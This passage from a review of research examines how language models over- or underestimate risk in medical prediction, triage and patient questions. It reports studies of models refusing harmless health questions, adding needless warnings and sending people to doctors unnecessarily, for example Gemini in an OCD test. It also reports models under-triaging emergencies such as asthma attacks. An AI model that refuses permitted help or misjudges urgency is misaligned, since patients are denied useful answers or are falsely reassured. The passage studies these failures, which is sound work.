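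Not knowing local rates probably contributes to over-prediction as well. MedJev's confidence closely matched its accuracy on three sets of medical questions (calibration errors of 0.03 to 0.06), so it isn't overconfident about everything. Lee and colleagues attribute its errors on patients to not accounting for how common each outcome is in the hospital. Using only 50 labeled patients, they rescaled its predictions and cut the calibration error for death from 0.29 to about 0.03, without changing the ranking.

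Older kinds of model also over-predict when applied to new patients. *Large Language Models and Artificial Neural Networks for Assessing 1-Year Mortality*, published in 2025, applied SWEDEHEART-AI, a conventional neural network, to heart-attack patients in MIMIC-IV. Only 48% as many patients died within a year as the network predicted.

### The prompt can change the predicted death rate

The wording of a question can greatly change how much a model overestimates risk, which suggests that the patients' records are not the only cause. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the discharge summaries of patients with 11 types of cancer and asked whether each patient would survive for 90 days. About 16% died. With one wording, the model predicted death for 69% of the patients, and with another, for 36%. The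 AUROC changed much less, from 0.83 to 0.86.

Predicting that everyone would survive would have been right 83.6% of the time. The model was right 46.9% of the time with the first wording and 75.1% with the second.

Zhan and colleagues then placed five other patients' summaries and outcomes before each case. The share of patients the model predicted would die fell to 18%, close to the true rate, whether the examples resembled the patient or were chosen at random. However, the model's ranking of patients got worse. It was also more likely to predict death when more of the example patients had died, even when the examples were random and so carried no information about the patient.

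The model's scores were also extreme. A well-calibrated score gives the highest accuracy with a threshold of 50%, but Qwen3-8B's accuracy was highest with thresholds of 99.8% or more. That alone doesn't justify using these thresholds in hospitals, because with them the model predicted death for only 9% of patients, and the average of its sensitivity and specificity fell from 0.75 to 0.65.

The model had to answer "POSITIVE" for survival and "NEGATIVE" for death, which makes the cause harder to identify. A preference for the word "NEGATIVE", which would be prediction bias in the strict sense, would look the same as pessimism about patients.

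ChatGPT's stated probabilities were also too high in a study of patients in intensive care after a brain hemorrhage. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.3 Instant 18 facts about each of 435 patients, 86 of whom died in hospital. With a plain prompt and a cut-off of 50%, it identified about 83 of the 86 deaths but also predicted death for about 154 of the 349 survivors. An XGBoost model trained on similar patients missed 36 deaths and wrongly predicted death for 17 survivors, so the 50% cut-off suited neither model.

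Kuo and colleagues also looked for the threshold that maximized the sum of sensitivity and specificity. It was 0.16 for XGBoost and between 0.74 and 0.88 for ChatGPT, depending on the prompt. For a perfectly calibrated model, this threshold equals the death rate, which was 20%. At this threshold the ROC curve has a slope of 1, so patients with exactly that score die at the average rate. ChatGPT's thresholds therefore suggest that when ChatGPT's estimate was around 80%, the real risk was closer to 20%.

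This conversion is rough, since the study did no formal calibration analysis. The prompt also asked for a "relative" likelihood of death and put all 435 patients in a single batch, so ChatGPT may have treated the numbers partly as a ranking. As in the cancer study, the examples in the prompt affected the results. Adding examples only of patients who had died lowered specificity from 56% to 38%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without examples raised specificity to 65% but lowered sensitivity from 97% to 90%.

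### Rarely calling the risk low

High sensitivity can make a model look safer than doctors even if it is no better at telling which patients will become ill. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) studies a complication of bleeding from a burst artery around the brain. In the two weeks after the bleed, part of the brain may lose its blood supply, which can cause a stroke. In the study, 45% of patients with this complication died in intensive care, compared with 15% of those without it.

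The researchers used the records of 216 patients at a hospital in Antalya, Turkey. GPT-5.5 Thinking and two intensive-care specialists rated each patient's risk of the complication as low, moderate or high, first from the data available on day 1, then from days 1 and 3, and finally from days 1, 3 and 5. The model also gave a percentage, while the specialists chose one of four ranges. A separate panel determined that 60 patients had developed the complication and 141 had not, and left out 15 unclear cases.

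Ay and colleagues counted a "false reassurance" whenever a patient who developed the complication had received a low rating. Among the 60 patients, the model made 7 false reassurances on day 1, 3 on day 3 and 2 on day 5. One specialist made between 7 and 9, and the other between 10 and 14.

The model achieved this by rating fewer patients low risk. It gave a low rating in 21.8% of all its assessments, compared with about 40% for the specialists. Among patients who never developed the complication, it gave a low rating in only 30.5% of assessments, compared with about 53% for the specialists. Its AUROC was 0.70 to 0.75, and the specialists' was 0.71 to 0.76. The specialists could have matched its record on false reassurance by lowering their own thresholds.

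The model's percentages were much better calibrated than its underuse of "low" might suggest. On day 1, they showed almost no overall overestimation. By day 5, they were somewhat high. The study's calibration figures imply that when the model stated a 50% risk, the real risk was about 41%, a far smaller error than MedJev's. Much of the model's caution may therefore have come from where it drew the line between "low" and "moderate", which the study didn't define by a percentage.

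The study can't show whether that line was too cautious, because it didn't measure the harm from missed complications or the cost of extra scans and monitoring. Some of the later improvement may also have come from recognizing the complication rather than predicting it, because 16 of the 60 patients already showed documented signs of it by day 5. The study included only patients still under follow-up on day 5, so it left out many of the sickest.

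### Small errors and errors in the other direction

GPT-5.6-Sol, another OpenAI model, made realistic predictions of cancer survival over the first few years. Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, gave it short descriptions of patients from two American groups, each covering five types of cancer. Its average predictions were closest to the observed survival rates in the first three years for one group and the first five for the other. Over longer periods, it increasingly underestimated survival for nearly all the cancers.

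The conventional survival models in the study also erred. For breast cancer in one group and prostate cancer in the other, they consistently overestimated survival while GPT-5.6-Sol underestimated it. The conventional models ranked patients better in every comparison. For prostate cancer in one group, GPT-5.6-Sol's estimates of survival time were slightly closer to the truth on average, but its ranking score was 0.75, compared with 0.82 for the conventional model. MedJev showed the reverse pattern, with good ranking but badly inflated probabilities.

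In Lee and colleagues' study, Qwen3.5-2B had a calibration error of only 0.02 for in-hospital death, but this is weak evidence of good judgment. A model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have an error of about 0.03 for death and 0.21 for readmission within 30 days, which happened to 20.5% of patients. Qwen3.5-2B's error for readmission was 0.19, and it ranked patients by readmission risk no better than chance. The model seems to have given nearly everyone a low probability, which produces a low calibration error when the outcome is rare.

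*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested models on 31 datasets and found that models often gave probabilities that were consistently too high or too low on a given task, even when they ranked cases well. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B both showed this pattern. A model can therefore misjudge the overall level of risk without generally leaning toward caution.

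*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review, describes a study that compared ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini with mental health professionals in assessing suicide risk among veterans. The chatbots underestimated the risk in the most acute cases and overestimated it in the least acute. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran, so its recommendations were far more cautious than its ratings. Another study in the review found that an early version of ChatGPT consistently underestimated the risk of a suicide attempt.

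Sepsis is hard for general models to predict. Jang and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on intensive-care records in which about 4% of patients were about to develop sepsis. GPT-5.1 had an AUROC of 0.72, while the best specialized model reached 0.90. With ranking that weak, any threshold that catches most cases also produces many false alarms.

A language model can still reduce false alarms when its task is narrower. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, published in 2025, added one to COMPOSER, a conventional sepsis predictor. The language model read a patient's clinical notes only when COMPOSER's score was close to the alarm threshold, and assessed whether the patient had sepsis or a condition that resembles it. The combined system gave fewer false alarms than COMPOSER alone and performed about as well on new hospital patients as on past records.

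## Refusals, hedging and their effect on patients

Chatbots usually answer patients in text rather than with a risk score, so their caution takes other forms. A model may refuse a harmless question, add warnings, send the patient to a doctor whatever the problem, or reject a reasonable treatment because it has drawbacks. Tests suggest that models seldom refuse ordinary health questions and now add few disclaimers, but still recommend professional help very often. It is less clear whether this caution harms patients, because the main argument that it does has little direct evidence.

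### Refusing safe questions

To test for over-refusal, researchers write questions that sound dangerous but aren't. *CLINIC* tested 13 models on such questions in 15 languages, which it sorted into three groups by how much training text each language has. Of the 39 average refusal rates (one for each model and language group), 36 were below 5%. GPT-4o-mini's rates never exceeded 0.2%. The exceptions were Gemini 1.5 Flash (11%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (9%) and Llama-3.2-3B (7.4%), all in the middle group of Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali. Scarce training text can't fully explain these higher rates, because the same three models refused less often in languages with even less of it, such as Hausa and Somali.

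In *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reported much higher refusal rates. They had a language model rewrite 2,306 harmful health requests as harmless ones that still sounded suspicious, then kept the 31,920 prompts that at least four of seven safety filters classified as not harmful. Of the hardest 1,000 or so, GPT-5 refused 66.8%, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 50.1%, Gemini 3 Pro refused 46.9% and Qwen-Max refused 0.1%.

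GPT-5's refusal rate of two thirds on the hardest set doesn't show how often it refuses patients' questions, because the set contains only prompts that at least 10 of the 30 tested models had refused. This selection meant that the average refusal rate had to be at least 33%, and it was about 42%. Some of the prompts also don't look harmless. One asks for a way of "reframing dermoscopy hues so they buttress an illusory melanocytic story", which reads like a request to make a skin image support a false diagnosis. Fifteen models refused it, and a careful dermatologist might also refuse.

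Zhang and colleagues detected refusals by searching for keywords. A separate model judged that GPT, Claude and Gemini models often gave at least a partial answer to prompts in the same set, so some of the counted refusals may have contained useful help. A low refusal rate doesn't guarantee useful answers. Meditron-7B, a small medical model, refused only 6.9% of the hardest prompts but gave a useful answer to fewer than 10%.

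*CARES* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used prompts at four levels of harm, from harmless to severe, and disguised many of them, for example as fiction. A model classified each response as acceptance, caution or refusal. A cautious response to a harmless prompt scored zero, the same as a refusal. This is strict, because the paper's own example of a cautious response is a balanced discussion of childhood vaccines.

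The 26 models had overall safety scores between 0.53 and 0.71, where 1 is perfect. These scores can't rank models by over-refusal because they also fall when a model complies with harmful requests. A model that refused everything would get full marks at the three harmful levels and none at the harmless level. With equal numbers of prompts at each level, it would score 0.75, higher than any model in the study. Chen and colleagues did find that models were more likely to misjudge harmless prompts as risky when the prompts were disguised.

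### Fewer disclaimers, many referrals

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, found that newer models give fewer medical disclaimers, the opposite of what we would expect if developers were making models steadily more cautious. They put 500 common patient questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each, and counted explicit statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

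The yearly averages depend on which models they include. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. The 2024 models had very different disclaimer rates, such as 2.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 57.2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. But disclaimers also declined within each company's models. OpenAI's rate fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5, and Google's fell from 57.2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

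The study also reports that disclaimers fell from 19.6% to 1.05% of answers to questions about medical images, but its own detailed results don't support so large a drop. In 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers to 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays and roughly 26% of those about mammograms and skin images. Weighting the four 2025 models equally gives an average of about 10%.

Sharma and colleagues consider the decline dangerous because patients may mistake a fluent answer for a professional opinion. But they didn't count "consult your physician" as a disclaimer, and models still often give that advice. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models 19 mental health cases, each written as if by a clinician, a relative or the patient. Of the 35,055 responses, 85% recommended seeing a professional, while 11% contained a disclaimer. Patients and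 relatives got the recommendation 95% of the time, and clinicians 66%. There was no clear trend from older to newer models.

Most of these referrals were probably reasonable. Seventeen of the 19 cases describe conditions such as depression, schizophrenia and anorexia at a severity where treatment is worth considering. The other two describe grief three weeks after a spouse's death and ordinary stress. Flathers and colleagues deliberately set no correct answers, so their totals can't show how many referrals were excessive. Their 11% figure also doesn't show that disclaimers are returning, because they asked only about mental health, where several earlier models added disclaimers unusually often. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, added one to 80.7% of its mental health answers.

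Evidence on refusals is more mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers for a robot that assists patients. The models refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average, and 44 of them refused less than 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 (33.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (25.9%) refused more than other Claude models. On Zhang and colleagues' hardest prompts, GPT-5 refused 66.8% and the older GPT-4.1 refused 48.2%, but the newest Qwen models refused almost none. Caution has therefore grown in some models and shrunk in others, and the result also depends on which form of caution a study measures.

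### Avoiding the middle verdict

Some medical questions need an answer between yes and no. In *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could check the recommendations of a molecular tumor board, a group of specialists who use the genetic changes in a patient's cancer to choose a treatment. They created 500 synthetic lung cancer cases, each with a proposed drug, and asked models to label the proposal "Supported", "Partially Supported", "Unsupported" or "Insufficient Information". "Partially Supported" means that the drug suits the tumor but an oncologist should review the choice, for instance because the patient is very frail.

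Ashrafi and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with four prompting methods each, and every prompt defined that label. Sixty cases called for it. GPT-4o-mini with the simplest prompt used it correctly in 10 of them. The other seven combinations of model and prompt each used it correctly at most once, so miss rates ranged from 83.3% to 100%.

Many of the errors weren't cautious, although the paper calls the pattern "clinical over-refusal". When GPT-4o worked through a checklist, it labeled 29 of the 60 drugs "Unsupported" and approved the other 31 as "Supported" without the review they needed. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o also approved 24 of 60 proposals that lacked critical information about the patient. These results suggest that the models preferred a definite answer, whether yes or no.

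The checklist setup still scored 90.1 out of 100 on the benchmark's safety measure. For the "Partially Supported" cases, a model only has to avoid answering "Supported", so one that rejected all 60 drugs would get full marks on those cases. Developers who chose a model by this measure could end up with one that rejects useful treatments.

Two oncologists independently labeled 50 of the cases, most of them chosen because AI systems had disagreed about them. One oncologist agreed with the benchmark on all 50, and the other agreed on 34. Even the second oncologist chose the middle label, "Partially Supported", in 8 of the 10 cases where the benchmark did, so specialists can evidently use it. GPT-4o with the checklist labeled all 10 "Unsupported".

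The oncologists disagreed most about missing information. The benchmark requires a record of the patient's physical condition and earlier treatment before any verdict, but the second oncologist was often willing to judge from the molecular evidence. That doctor agreed with only 1 of 10 "Insufficient Information" labels, and by that standard the benchmark is too cautious. The same team's rule-based program, which uses no language model, missed only 4 of the 60 "Partially Supported" cases, but its rules and the benchmark's labels share a design. The two OpenAI models date from 2024, so newer ones may handle that label better.

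### Warnings and health anxiety

A needless warning is a nuisance for most people, but Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that it can be dangerous for people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). They call the problem over-alignment, by analogy with overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely. They suspect that developers overemphasize safety, partly to protect themselves from liability.

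A person with OCD may be tormented by doubt about a remote danger and repeatedly ask for reassurance. An assistant that lists rare complications or recommends watching for symptoms gives that person new things to check. Guo and colleagues describe physical harms that could follow, including skin damage from excessive washing, unnecessary medical tests and infections caught during needless visits. Fear of contamination may also keep someone from going to a clinic when they need care. The researchers concede that models probably won't recommend these behaviors directly, but suggest that models reinforce the anxiety behind them.

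To look for overcautious answers, the researchers wrote 21 questions, drawing on the experience of two team members who have or have had OCD. In August 2025, they entered the questions on the public websites of three assistants without mentioning any mental health condition. One of the people who had created the questions then tagged the answers, with the models' names hidden. The published rates convert to these counts:

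| Answers out of 21 that… | Gemini 2.5 Flash | ChatGPT-5 | Qwen-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| recommended an unnecessary medical visit | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| acknowledged that the risk was low | 13 | 20 | 21 |
| emphasized the worst outcome | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| refused to help | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| offered help with anxiety | 0 | 5 | 5 |

One user asked about chest pain that doctors had evaluated more than 20 times and found benign. Gemini replied that it wasn't a medical professional and that the user should see a provider if worried. ChatGPT advised against an emergency visit, suggested ways to manage anxiety and explained which new symptoms would need attention. Another user asked about rabies after a dog had passed close by and possibly touched them. Gemini recommended treating any skin exposed to saliva and contacting medical authorities right away, while the other two assistants called the risk very low.

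The test shows that assistants sometimes give such answers, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. With 21 questions, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's rate of unnecessary referrals runs from about 33% to 72%. A second person checked only 10 answers, and average agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.53). The two raters agreed perfectly about unnecessary visits, but only one of the 10 answers had that tag. They agreed barely more than chance would predict on whether an answer was "balanced". The test also included no real emergencies, so an assistant that reassured everybody would have done well.

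The paper does not measure how the answers affected readers and relies on earlier research for that part of its argument. Doherty-Torstrick and colleagues found in 2016 that people with high health anxiety felt more anxious after checking symptoms online, while those with low health anxiety felt relieved. Wetzel and colleagues found in 2024 that more than half of the people who used symptom-checker apps scored above a clinical cutoff for health anxiety.

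These findings make it plausible that many people who ask chatbots about symptoms are vulnerable, but they don't show that cautious wording harms them, because the 2016 result comes from comparing groups of people rather than kinds of answer. Reassuring answers could also do harm. Therapy for OCD tries to reduce reassurance-seeking, and being told not to worry may bring brief relief while slowing recovery. For this reason, Guo and colleagues counted direct reassurance as neither good nor bad. ChatGPT and Qwen gave it in more than half of their answers, which might not help someone who asks the same question every night.

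### Not knowing who is asking

Guo and colleagues agree with the clinical advice that people with OCD shouldn't ask chatbots for reassurance at all, but point out that many people with OCD don't know they have it. Two studies they cite found average delays of about 5 and 13 years between first symptoms and diagnosis.

A more difficult objection is that a general assistant can't know who is asking, so an answer that calms an anxious person might falsely reassure a sick one. For very small risks, the assistant doesn't need to know. If a dog passed by without biting or licking anyone, the assistant can accurately tell any reader that rabies is extremely unlikely.

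When a missed case would be catastrophic, even a large minority of anxious users may justify only a modest change in the decision threshold. In an invented example, if a missed case is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm is for most users, the threshold is 1.0%. If 40% of users are anxious and a false alarm is five times as harmful for them, the average harm of a false alarm is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6, and the threshold rises to 2.6 / 102.6, or about 2.5%.

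Guo and colleagues would object to this calculation because they consider it wrong to accept the distress of vulnerable people in order to protect everyone else. They think better reasoning could reduce needless alarm without missing more illness. They also oppose giving assistants users' mental health records for privacy reasons, and want models to recognize anxiety from the wording of a question instead. In their test, the three assistants did so in only 7 to 9 of the 21 answers.

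Wording is an unreliable way to identify OCD, though. The paper treats "I'm not sure if it touched me" as a classic sign of OCD, but anyone who hadn't seen the dog clearly might write the same thing. An assistant that wrongly attributed a patient's worry to anxiety could talk them out of care they needed, and people with health anxiety get seriously ill too.

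## When models underestimate risk or hold back

Early tests of ChatGPT in triage found too little caution. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* compared its advice for 37 emergency-department patients with the judgment of at least two of three physicians. ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsafe advice for 15 patients and was never too cautious. ChatGPT 4.0 gave unsafe advice for 8 and was too cautious for 1. The sample left little room for excess caution, because most people who have already gone to an emergency department need care, but 15 unsafe answers out of 37 is still a poor result. Newer models also make such errors, including in tasks other than advising patients.

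### ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature of its consumer chatbot, on January 7, 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). The ChatGPT Health error rates that Hua and colleagues cite come from this study.

The team wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They also varied four details in each of the 60 versions: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether the patient mentioned an obstacle to getting care, and whether someone else had offered an opinion about the symptoms. Each detail had two options, so each version had 16 variants, for a total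 of 960 responses.

Each prompt required the model to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). Three physicians independently assigned the correct levels from clinical guidelines and their own experience. They settled on a single level for half of the vignettes and accepted two neighboring levels for the other half, the "edge" cases. The results for the clear cases were:

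| Correct level | Vignettes | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health over-triaged in 83 of its 128 responses to cases at the mildest level, mostly by one step, and sent none of those patients to the emergency department. It under-triaged in 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies, each time advising a visit within 24 to 48 hours.

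Ramaswamy and colleagues interpret this as a pull toward the middle of the scale, and the edge cases support that interpretation. In 24 of the 30 edge vignettes, the physicians accepted either C or D (the emergency department), and the model chose the less urgent option 72.7% of the time. Across all 30, it did so 60.8% of the time, which implies a rate of only about 14% in the six vignettes where the emergency department wasn't an acceptable answer. The model therefore tended to avoid the top of the scale but leaned toward more urgent care elsewhere.

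The four emergency vignettes cover only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood). The asthma patient, a 36-year-old man who had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief, accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health correctly described his slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that he wasn't breathing well enough, then discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences.

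The model did not under-triage any patient in 128 further responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn aortas. Adding these to the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. The 52% rate therefore mostly reflects one kind of patient, whose danger lies in how the illness is developing rather than in a well-known set of symptoms.

Missing information explains much of the excess caution but not the missed emergencies. When home care was appropriate, the model over-triaged in 95.3% of responses without test results or other findings and in 34.4% with them. For a young man with a sore throat, including a negative strep test reduced needless referrals from 13 out of 16 to zero. In emergencies, under-triage was more common with the findings (56.2%) than without them (46.9%), but the difference could be due to chance.

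### A friend's reassurance

Patients often repeat what friends and relatives think of their symptoms. When the prompt included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 edge-case responses, compared with 8 of 240 without such a remark. The effect was statistically significant in edge cases but not in clear cases.

This is weaker evidence of dangerous under-triage than it may seem. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were toward less urgent care and 19 toward more. The remarks included both false alarms and false reassurance, so a shift toward more urgent care may simply reflect a false alarm. Of the 32 shifts that occurred with a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted.

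ChatGPT Health's suicide-prevention banner, which links to a crisis line, was less predictable. A 27-year-old patient wrote that they had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained no test results, but in none when the researchers added normal results, which have no bearing on suicide risk.

The product has probably changed since January 2026. OpenAI has since reported that ChatGPT has improved at recognizing when a situation may need urgent attention. Healthcare Brew (2026) noted in its coverage of the study that the company had also said the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". Ramaswamy and colleagues answer that people in an emergency will use it anyway.

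### Letters or free text

The main objection to the study is its multiple-choice format. Patients don't ask a chatbot to pick from lettered options, and the prompt told the model to choose one even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much this matters.

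They first used 17 scenarios of their own. For an asthma case, they asked five models to answer with a letter 25 times and in free text 25 times. When they required a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. All three recommended it every time in free text. The two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

The team then put the 60 original vignettes to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This time the free-text advantage disappeared:

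| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, 4 emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Fraile Navarro and colleagues accordingly withdrew their earlier general claim that natural conversation rescues the models' triage.

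The free-text misses were milder than the word "under-triage" suggests. For the patient with ketoacidosis and no laboratory results, the models advised checking glucose and ketones at once, being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The two language models that scored the answers were told to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it, so they often recorded this advice as C, "within 24–48 hours". The four-level scale has no same-day option. Every free-text miss on the four emergency vignettes received a C. Across all 60 vignettes, about 60% of the free-text answers made going to the emergency department depend on something the patient still had to check or report.

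Doctors also disagree about the right answers. A physician on Fraile Navarro and colleagues' team didn't think the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department, although Ramaswamy and colleagues' three physicians had agreed that he did. That physician also rated 20 of 23 sampled answers safe. One doctor's view of so few answers can't settle who is right, but it shows that some of the counted errors depend on which doctor judges them.

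These six models didn't lean strongly in one direction either. Of the scorers' 1,440 judgments in the patient-message, free-text condition, 170 were over-triage and 137 were under-triage. The under-triage rate was 4.7% when a case included test results or vital signs and 14.3% when it didn't. The over-triage rate differed less, at 10.6% with them and 13.1% without.

### What the model had worked out before answering

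The answer format can raise or lower accuracy. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave three smaller open models the same 60 cases, written as patients' messages. When the models answered in free text instead of choosing a letter, accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 4B, but fell by 10.0 points for Gemma 3 12B and by 6.7 points for Qwen3-8B. The Qwen3-8B difference wasn't statistically significant.

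The smaller Gemma model did worse in multiple choice than in free text mostly because of one repeated mistake. In 14 cases that it got right only in free text, it chose the letter for "within weeks" when the right answer was "within 24–48 hours". When the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which option, its accuracy rose from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to its free-text score of 71.7%. The original order of the options therefore contributed to what looked like poor clinical judgment.

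The researchers also tested whether the models internally represented the urgency of a case before answering. They trained probes, the simple classifiers that Liu and colleagues also used, to identify emergencies from a model's internal activations as it read the case. The probes' AUROC was 0.95 to 1.00 in both formats. Just before the answer, it fell to 0.80 to 0.88 in the Gemma models and to about 0.5, or chance, in Qwen.

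This suggests that the models go wrong when turning their reading of the case into an answer, but the evidence is less conclusive than an AUROC near 1 implies. The 60 cases are 30 scenarios in two versions with the same correct answer. The researchers tested each probe on one case at a time after training it on the other 59, so the training data nearly always included the other version of the same scenario. The match between formats is also partly automatic, because the models process text from left to right and the multiple-choice instructions came after the case, so they couldn't affect how a model processed it.

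A probe can also miss information that the model uses. Qwen chose an acceptable letter in about three quarters of the cases, even though the probe found nothing useful at the point of decision. Conversely, a probe may find information that plays no part in the answer. When the researchers altered the internal features of Gemma 3 4B most closely tied to the answer format, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed.

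### What the format excuses

The 52% figure is a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies because it comes from two conditions, one answer format and a contested standard for asthma. Same-day advice with clear instructions about when to go to the hospital is also safer than the letter C alone.

But the format can't explain why ChatGPT Health recognized every stroke and missed most of the asthma attacks, since it answered both by choosing a letter. Yamin and colleagues, who reanalyzed the result as a problem of where the model sets its threshold, found that other models caught 94% to 100% of the same emergencies. The six newer models also did poorly in every format on the asthma case without test results. They sent that patient to the emergency department in only 4 of 12 runs with the original prompt, and less often in the other three conditions.

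The miss rate that Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest for ChatGPT Health itself understates how often it misses emergencies. They ran only the basic variant of each vignette, a white man with no obstacle to care and no remark from a friend, and ChatGPT Health missed one of the four basic emergency variants. One of the three it caught was the asthma case without test results, and that was the only one of the case's 16 variants in which it sent the patient to the emergency department.

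The team also goes too far in arguing that the models' advice stayed the same and only its score changed. The models wrote a new response for each format, so they may actually have recommended less urgent care when they wrote in prose. The team acknowledges this as a limitation of the study.

Under-triage also occurs in tests that don't require models to answer with a letter. In the respiratory study by Xiao and colleagues, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of the 50 high-risk questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. Gemini and Grok under-triaged these questions at higher rates (16% and 22%) than they over-triaged the less serious ones.

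### Withholding a diagnosis

When the task is to confirm a particular diagnosis, models often say no too readily. Yu and colleagues gave 13 models up to 448 facts about a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care, such as vital signs, blood tests and severity scores. The model had to answer yes or no to whether the patient had a named disease, one of 200. All 13 were better at rejecting a diagnosis that the patient didn't have than at confirming one that the patient did. These five show the range:

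| Model | Confirmed the disease when present | Rejected it when absent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 23% | 69% |

Yu and colleagues call this a bias toward "healthy" predictions, but every patient in the dataset was in intensive care, and a "no" meant only that the patient lacked one particular disease. A model could therefore answer "no" even if it also assessed the patient as gravely ill.

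Some of the rejections may also have been reasonable. The models received no doctors' notes or scans, and they had to answer yes or no using only the facts provided, even when uncertain. Three physicians on the team judged the data sufficient for reliable diagnosis, but one of the diseases was degeneration of the spine in the neck, and blood tests and vital signs reveal little about that condition.

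The lean toward "no" was modest on the models' own confidence scale. Yu and colleagues found that lowering the cut-off from 0.50 to between 0.43 and 0.48 would balance the two error rates. This would raise the share of diseases GPT-4o confirmed from 52% to 65%.

The exact figures need caution because some can't be right. In one part of the benchmark, each pair of patients shares a disease, and the model passes only if it confirms the disease in both. The paper reports that Mistral-7B was right about 15.6% of individual patients but right about both patients in 28.0% of pairs. These figures conflict, because being right about both patients in 28% of pairs means being right about at least 28% of individual patients.

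Models sometimes erred the other way on this task. In one response, Gemini 2.5 attributed a sleep disorder to a 78-year-old who didn't have that diagnosis. It reasoned that intensive care disturbs sleep and that nothing ruled the disorder out, so it answered "yes" to avoid underdiagnosis.

The careful answer to a medical question can be "yes" or "no", depending on what a "yes" leads to. In *mFARM*, Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues (2025) asked four small open models whether emergency patients needed immediate intervention and whether hospital patients should receive opioid painkillers. They treat "yes" as the safer default for the emergency question and "no" for the opioid question. Before further training, the models often gave the same answer for almost every patient. In several cases their accuracy was close to 50%, which is the score for always giving the same answer on these balanced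 datasets. A model that always says "no" would seem reckless on the emergency question and cautious on the opioid question, even though it ignores the patient's details in both cases.

### Doing nothing in the medical record

Some newer systems act on patients' records as well as answering questions. In *World Feedback for Clinical Agents* (Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026), a model works in a simulated record system, where it might look up a patient's potassium level, compare it with a threshold, and order a replacement dose if the level is too low. The benchmark has 463 tasks that call for an action and 45 where the model should do nothing.

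| Model | Passed when action was needed | Passed when no action was needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.3% | 71.1% |
| Mistral Large | 49.0% | 64.4% |
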